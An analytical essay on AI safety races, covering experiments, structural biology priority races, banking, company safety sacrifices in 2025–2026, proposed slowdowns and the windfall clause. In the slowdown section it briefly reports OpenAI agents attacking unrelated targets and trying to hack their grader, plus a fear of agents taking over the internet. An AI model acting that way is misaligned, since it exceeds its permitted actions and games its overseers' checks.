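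Willingness to take risks, measured before the race, didn't predict who worked unsafely either. Each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later, and 64 percent of its choices were unsafe. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lower risk made people less careful.

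### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. Among players who had just worked safely and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of switching to unsafe work were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. But in another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout the race, the figure is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

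The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just worked safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe work by about a third. If falling behind had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong 4.8 percent of the time. That figure rises to 11.3 percent when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. But players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival were slightly more likely to work unsafely again if they were further ahead.

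As in a winner-take-all AI race, the loser of the game gets none of the prize, and a lead of half a step is enough to win it. But the prize was the same in every race, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of abundance. The payoffs suggest that a larger prize might increase the pressure to match an unsafe rival, because the loser's payoff doesn't grow with the prize. With a prize of 1,000 and a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing an unsafe rival would earn 51.8 on average by working unsafely and still only 5.4 by working safely.

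The risk was also private, so a careful player lost nothing when a careless winner suffered a setback. If the setback had hit both players, safe work would have protected the rival too, and players would have had to decide how much they cared about that.

### The same race between language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, people had worked unsafely 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22 and 33 percent.

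People also varied much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group 760 sequences of play by similarity and found 11 patterns. People showed all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns. Nearly all of the two Claude models' sequences fell into two patterns, both of which began with a safe move by each player.

Some models responded to the risk far more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

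The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on whether the model was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 and its rival, another copy of the same model, usually made the same choice, probably because both were responding to the same level of risk rather than because one was copying the other.

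Instructions mattered more than any of this. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. A company that let a model make such decisions could therefore get almost any level of caution, depending on which model it chose and how it described the job.

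It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better. But a model can produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race, so its choices may be weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety.

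Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Adding players didn't steadily increase unsafe work. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe work went from 16 to 27 to 22 percent, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These races kept the fixed prize and the private risk, and adding a player also changed the payments in each round, so they are a poor test of theories in which a bigger prize makes a race more dangerous by attracting more companies.

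### Tournaments with different prizes

Other laboratory experiments come closer to testing the effect of the gap between winning and losing. In a typical tournament, several people do a task or choose a gamble, and the experimenter pays them by rank. The experimenter can make the tournament more winner-take-all without changing the total prize. For example, two players might compete for £10 and nothing instead of £6 and £4.

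Fernández Domingos and Han review these studies, which go back to 1987. People often took more risk when a contest was closer to winner-take-all, when they had little chance of winning, or when a gamble could improve their rank. This agrees with the theory of risk-taking in contests. But the results also varied with the rules of the contest, the player's gender and current rank, and whether the player had won or lost earlier contests.

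Like the AI race, these tournaments reward winners more than losers, but they vary the winner's share of the prize rather than its size. Few let players progress faster by taking risks that accumulate, as AI developers might by skipping safety work, and none let one player's gamble destroy the prize for everyone.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biology offers a test in which the size of the prize does vary. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and some proteins are worth far more to a scientist's career than others. A protein linked to a common disease may lead to a paper in a top journal, while an obscure bacterial protein may attract little attention.

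*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models two scientists who each decide whether to start a project and how long to work on it. Greater project value raises the rewards for first and second place in the same proportion, so it doesn't directly affect how long a scientist works on the project. But scientists put more effort into starting valuable projects, so a scientist working on one is more likely to have a rival, and therefore hurries. A wider gap between the rewards for first and second place also makes scientists hurry.

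To test the model, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the protein structures they have solved. To estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper. They based the prediction on facts known at the start, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

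The databank also supplies unusually good measures of quality. One is resolution, similar to the sharpness of a photograph. Another is how well the proposed structure fits data the scientists set aside while building it. A third is the number of parts with chemically unlikely angles. The databank calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them. Hill and Stein combined all three into one index.

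They then compared very promising proteins, at the 90th percentile, with unpromising ones, at the 10th:

| Outcome | Difference for very promising proteins |
|---|---|
| Chance that two teams were racing | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from about 1.8 years |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

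A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter. This can matter in practice because about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not sharp enough to meet a common standard for designing drugs.

### Competition or difficulty?

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality difference arises because promising proteins are harder to solve well. Larger proteins are usually harder, but accounting for size reduced the difference by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose promising proteins more often. The promising projects were still about 0.5 standard deviations lower in quality.

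Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which could lower the quality of their structures even without competition. Hill and Stein's best check for this uses publicly funded research groups whose mission is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to care about being first, but difficult proteins should be hard for them too. Their structures were about 0.3 standard deviations lower in quality for very promising proteins, compared with 0.7 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining difference of about 0.4 to competition.

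The true effect could be larger, because the public groups may also compete a little, or smaller, if they and other scientists chose proteins that differed in ways the data don't show. But the timing supports Hill and Stein's explanation. The public groups spent longer on promising proteins, as one would expect if those proteins were harder, while other scientists spent less time on them.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in a survey of 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that a rival was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned 3.4 percent fewer quality checks overall, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating a key experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields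 surveyed gave similar answers.

The scientists were describing what they would do in imaginary projects, and they may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Taken at face value, though, their answers suggest that having a rival reduces the time people spend on a project much more than the number of checks they run. An AI company under pressure might similarly run every planned test but spend less time studying the results.

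This is the best evidence here that a bigger prize can reduce care, apparently because it draws more competitors. Valuable proteins attracted more researchers, and competition led them to rush. The high cost of entry may weaken this effect in AI.

Science also differs from AI because scientists can repair much of the damage from careless work by repeating it more carefully, which nobody could do after an AI disaster. Other teams later solved many of the rushed protein structures again, which recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Despite this large cost, other scientists could still use the databank and compete to solve the next protein.

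### How much does it cost to come second?

In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the gap between winning and losing. They found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had independently finished the same structure before any of their results became public. The teams that published second got 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. In a race between two teams, the loser received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all.

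The losing team was also nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and its members received about 20 percent fewer citations for their later work.

A team's reputation affected how the credit was divided. A well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known laboratory received only 46 percent when it won. An AI company with a trusted name and established customers might similarly keep much of its business after a newcomer overtook it.

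Scientists expected losing to be much worse than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine being beaten after they had submitted a paper:

| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business-school magazine.

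An error of this size could make a race much more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that leads by 0.3 can be completely safe if the winner–loser gap is 0.21. If both teams mistakenly believe that the gap is 0.59, the leader cuts its safety to about 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster, even though neither team wanted to be careless.

The comparison is limited because the 21 percent figure comes from teams that had finished their work. Teams that had collected their data but not finished took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results than teams beaten at the end, often because they broadened the project or built on the winner's findings. A team that gave up before collecting any data wouldn't appear in the study.

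It is also hard to know whether AI developers make the same mistake. Structural biologists had a public database with the outcomes of more than a thousand finished races, and they still overestimated how much losing would hurt them. AI companies have no comparable record of what happens to a company that reaches AGI second. Their leaders could be too pessimistic about losing for the same reasons, or they could be right that the next race will be unlike earlier ones.

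### Banks with something to lose

The studies of players and scientists are about competition for a prize, while banking offers evidence about companies that already have something valuable. A bank needs a license, called a charter, to operate. A charter can be worth a lot of money when the law limits how many banks can compete in an area, and a bank that fails loses its charter.

Suppose a bank can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn its shareholders $10 million or make the bank fail. The shareholders have put in $4 million, and deposit insurance covers any further losses. The gamble is worth $3 million to them on average, so they take it. If the bank also has a charter worth $20 million, which it would lose by failing, the same gamble loses them $7 million on average, and they refuse.

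Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks became riskier because growing competition had reduced the value of their charters. He compared banks by the ratio of their market value to the accounting value of their assets, which should be higher for banks with valuable charters. Banks with a high ratio had more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought these banks were safer.

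This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that valuable charters made banks careful. Investors may pay more for a well-run bank, which is also likely to be safer. And because Keeley measured capital at market value, a more valuable charter would automatically make a bank look better capitalized.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that protection from competition could have the opposite effect. Their argument is theoretical, and it depends on the assumption that the businesses that borrow from banks choose how much risk to take, whereas in Keeley's argument the banks choose. In Boyd and De Nicoló's model, these businesses take more risk when loans cost more.

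For example, suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that has a 60 percent chance of returning $130 and otherwise returns nothing. If the bank charges 3 percent interest, the owner keeps $17 from the safe project and an average of $16.20 from the risky one, so the owner chooses the safe project. If the bank has few competitors and charges 10 percent, the owner keeps $10 from the safe project and an average of $12 from the risky one. The owner now chooses the risky project, which makes the bank more likely to lose its money.

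This reply matters for banking but has no obvious equivalent in AI. A dominant AI company could charge its customers more, but higher prices wouldn't make its models more likely to escape human control. AI companies also choose for themselves how quickly to develop their models and how much to test them. In this respect they resemble the banks in Keeley's argument more than those in Boyd and De Nicoló's.

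The AI race also differs from banking in that a careful developer has no protection from a rival's disaster. A bank's failure may frighten depositors elsewhere, but a careful competitor usually survives with its charter intact and may take over the failed bank's customers.

A charter is also a source of income that a bank already has, whereas AI developers have yet to win most of the wealth they hope for. The closest equivalent to a charter in AI is an established business such as Google's.

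## What have AI companies given up for safety as the stakes rose?

AI companies have given up money, computing power, capability and time for safety, and some have said how much. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicize what they gave up than to mention the tests they skipped.

### Money

Misuse filters are the best-documented running cost. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are AI models that monitor conversations and block answers that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models for customers.

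Safety filters that account for 5 percent of the cost of running models can equal a much larger share of profit. If Anthropic spent half of its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026 on running models, and filters made up 5 percent of that spending, they cost about $400 million, equal to a quarter of its operating profit. Amodei worried that this could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its filters even though all the companies would be better off if everyone kept theirs.

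Research has reduced the computing power that safety filters need. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that an early version increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer design that would add only about 1 percent to computing costs. A company that keeps its filters as these costs fall may therefore get more safety even if it spends less on it.

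### Computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received that much. According to Kahn's unnamed sources, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By the time the article appeared, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

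Other OpenAI teams also worked on safety, so the company's total safety effort may have fallen less than this suggests. But this is still the clearest public case of a company promising a specific share of its computing power to safety and apparently not delivering it. The promise became more expensive to keep as chips grew more valuable after ChatGPT's success.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's supply grew. The promise covered a fixed amount, 20 percent of the 2023 supply, which would be only 2 percent of the total if the supply grew tenfold.

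Skilled researchers are scarce too. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), by November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Moving these people probably slows Anthropic more than hiring the same number of new safety researchers would, because it takes them away from improving its models.

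### Capability

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

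Moonshot had a particular reason to change the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights, and people who run a model on their own computers can remove its filters.

The loss doesn't seem to have hurt the model's standing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that in early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Few customers buy a model for its ability to attack computers, so the developer probably gave up less than it would have with an equal loss in ordinary programming ability.

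### Time

Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. Anthropic may have lost a great deal by waiting, though nobody can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

OpenAI later shortened its testing periods. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to examine new models (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). One GPT-4 tester said that testers had found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

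OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones, but people still need time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein similarly expected a rival to shorten their projects much more than it would reduce the number of checks they ran.

More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for them. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and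 improved its monitoring.

Delays like these cost more as a company grows. At its May 2026 run rate, Anthropic had sales of about $3.9 billion a month. A late launch that cut one month's sales by 5 percent would cost it about $200 million, whereas in 2022 it had almost no sales to lose.

### What the companies' rules say about rivals

The leading companies have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for, what precautions they will take, and what happens if a rival takes fewer.

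OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In announcing the framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" in that case. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

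The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some precautions to the whole industry, because they do little good unless every developer takes them. Google's own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. It allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme case, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3, from February 2026, which argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to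 commit to acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). According to Perrigo, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Polborn's model, in which the danger depends on the least careful player and the others gain nothing by being more careful. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's would stop it from fully matching that player, but a single developer with very weak safeguards could still lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

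Anthropic's remaining promise is closer to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear leader may do better by pausing even if its rival races. But the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it is ahead. The promise would be least likely to apply when the race was closest, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest in most of the models.

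### The companies call for a slowdown

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The following month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

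In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of that automation. The signatories included Sutskever, who had helped lead the OpenAI team that didn't get its computing power.

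Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

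His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. The first step was to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

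The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the call. Hassabis soon supported it too.

Their agreement is weak evidence that any of them would give up much for safety. In Gan's main calibration, a delay has to reduce the danger 33 times as much for a company to accept it alone as it does for the company to benefit when a rule makes every company delay. A company that cared only about profit could therefore sincerely support a common slowdown while still developing AI as fast as it could.

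Anthropic was still moving fast. METR studied the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this estimate only weeks before Anthropic announced its next step, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

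On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Amodei also announced an experiment with waiting periods. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

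### How much does a six-week delay slow AI?

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods and improving existing models during the delay, then use what they learn when the run begins.

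The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic kept it up for every new model, although researchers could continue working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Two groups have estimated its effect using the AI Futures Project's models:

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
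| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The last two estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the paper's estimate, a 60-day wait would delay ASI by only about four months.

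In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after the November one he revised his estimate to 85.

These estimates measure only how much later advanced AI would arrive, but a delay can have other benefits. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon.

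How much Anthropic gave up depends on how far the delay set it back. In Gan's main calibration, with three evenly matched companies, falling six weeks behind would lower a company's chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points, and falling two to three days behind would lower it by only about 0.1 points. If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay did little to slow AI, but Anthropic also gave up little of its chance of winning.

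### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's actions is that its leaders are worried about AI and willing to make sacrifices for safety. Amodei worked on AI's risks before he helped found the company. Moving more than 100 people off model building is a large sacrifice, and evaluators with employee-like access could expose the company if it only pretended to slow down.

Sincere concern could also explain why Anthropic didn't do more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay imagines a developer who thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the developer builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Such a developer would want everyone to slow down but wouldn't stop alone. But many developers could believe this about themselves, and they can't all be right.

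A second explanation is that Anthropic could risk slowing down because it was ahead. This fits its February policy, which promises a delay only if Anthropic is leading. The same commenter suggests that Chinese companies were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy, which would have made a delay less risky. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small, and OpenAI also delayed a model that autumn. Musk's support for a slowdown doesn't count against this explanation, since a company that is behind has a reason to want the leaders to slow down.

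Third, caution can improve a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If it works as he describes, better staff offset part of Anthropic's alignment tax, and its rivals have a reason to accept the tax too.

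Anthropic's reputation for safety had also been damaged. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Mowshowitz is skeptical of the race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages its rivals to race too. He also disputes that its record shows steady restraint. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure.

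The fourth explanation is that the companies were preparing for regulation or trying to please investors. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". The November announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI, and CyberScoop reports that House Democrats had promised to make regulating AI a priority. A company that expects new rules may try to influence them by adopting its preferred version first. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

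But we can't tell from a company's support for regulation whether it is sincere. A company that wants to be safe without losing the race has good reason to ask for a common rule, and so does one that wants to keep out newcomers. The details of the rules they ask for would be better evidence. For example, a license that only the largest companies can afford would help those companies much more than a limit on the computing power they use for research.

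The timing of the share sale is hard to interpret too. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. If it had expected investors to welcome the delay, it would have had a reason to announce it before the sale, because doing so could have raised more money. It may have waited because it expected them to dislike the news, or because it hadn't finished its plans before the sale.

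Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. The increase suggests that investors didn't consider the six-week delay a serious loss. It doesn't show that they reward caution, because some may have bought shares in response to rumors that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but what Anthropic does in January may help to separate them. If OpenAI or Google has moved ahead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay to finish its safety work, that would be much stronger evidence of sincere restraint than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would risk falling further behind. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its safety work was ready or it just didn't want to fall behind.

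### Too many things changed at once

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain its development at all. In 2026, the companies announced their most visible delays when the prize looked larger than ever. These delays don't necessarily contradict him, because the companies' revenue, their models' abilities and public pressure had also grown, and any of these could have made the companies more cautious.

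Suppose the growing danger from AI would have led a company to delay training by 12 weeks, but the growing prize led it to wait only six. An observer would see the company's first training delay come just as the prize reached a record size, and might conclude that a bigger prize makes companies more careful, when in this case it had halved the delay.

Evidence that points the other way has the same problem. OpenAI shortened its testing as the prize grew, but it was also releasing models more often and had better testing tools. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't as the prize grew, but by 2026 it had more serious rivals than in 2023, and there was still no law that would bind them.

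Comparing companies at a single moment would avoid some of these problems. If a bigger expected prize makes companies less careful, then among otherwise similar companies, those that expect the biggest prize should spend the smallest share of their resources on safety. But companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. Anthropic disclosed roughly how many people it moved to safety work, but that number doesn't show what share of its researchers now work on safety. OpenAI promised 20 percent of a total it hadn't published.

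Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, and protecting its weights keeps them from terrorists and competitors. A company could double its reported safety budget by including this work, which it would have paid for anyway.

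## Would sharing the winnings or binding every developer change the choice?

A company has less reason to cut corners on safety if it would do nearly as well when a careful rival wins. Developers could arrange this by promising in advance to share the winnings. Governments could also penalize unsafe deployment or limit how fast every developer may go, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind.

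### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the winnings is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues. A developer that signs such a clause commits to give a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Such profits are unlikely, so the developer gives up little expected revenue by signing. The original aim was to spread the benefits of AI fairly.

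Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make the race safer. They added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by the winner–loser gap. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. The letter d measures how far companies dislike the chosen causes. If d is 0, a donated dollar is as good to them as one they keep, and if d is 1, it is worth nothing to them. The clause changes the gap from e to:

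**e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)**

Suppose the loser would otherwise get nothing (e = 1) and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety is 0.3. If the winner has to give away half the prize and d is 0, the gap between winning and losing halves and the leader's safety doubles to 0.6. The second company has less reason to overtake because it values what the leader's donations would achieve.

| Clause | Winner–loser gap | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff |
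|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Half the prize, d = 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Half the prize, d = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Half the prize, d = 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the clause halves the leader's payoff and makes nobody safer. A company that cares only about its shareholders' profits is close to this case. The clause suits companies whose leaders already want to give money away.

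However, this result assumes that companies have no business outside the race. If they do, giving away part of the prize makes what they would keep smaller compared with what they already own. In Gan's calibration, a clause covering two thirds of the prize would cut the chance of disaster from 75 to 49 percent, even if the companies cared nothing for the causes receiving the money.

### Who would sign, and who would pay?

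A company that signs alone might help its rivals and hurt itself, so Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Each company then only has to compare a race in which everyone is bound with one in which nobody is.

If companies sign before they know who is ahead, the clause must cover the whole windfall to guarantee complete safety, because the top two might turn out to be tied. Companies gain from such a clause if d is at most 1 minus their expected payoff without it. When the gap is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 2, that limit is about 0.42 for two companies and 0.67 for five. The limit is higher for five because a more crowded race is more dangerous, so companies gain more from making it safe. Five companies would therefore sign even if they liked the causes somewhat less than a rival's victory.

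Once everyone knows who is ahead, a smaller share can be enough. If s is the leader's safety without a clause, the share that makes it completely safe is:

**(1 − s) / (1 − ds)**

For the leader in the table, this is 70 percent if d is 0 and 82 percent if d is 0.5. The leader gains from signing as long as d is below 1/(1 + s), which is about 0.77 here. Whenever the leader gains, its rivals do too. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe already has nothing to gain, and would refuse to sign unless it valued the causes as much as its own profits.

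The hardest problem is making the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues answer that companies rarely want to withdraw from the clause when they learn where they stand in the race, because they would lose the safety it brings. But that reason no longer applies once a company has won safely, because it no longer needs the clause to restrain anyone. In the third row of the table, breaking the promise would raise the value of winning from 0.75 to 1.

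A promise to share the winnings doesn't narrow the gap between winning and losing if rivals expect the winner to break it. A company can make its promise more believable by promising the money to causes it values, which makes keeping it less tempting, or by handing over shares before it wins.

### Promises and shareholdings that already exist

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it restructured and replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

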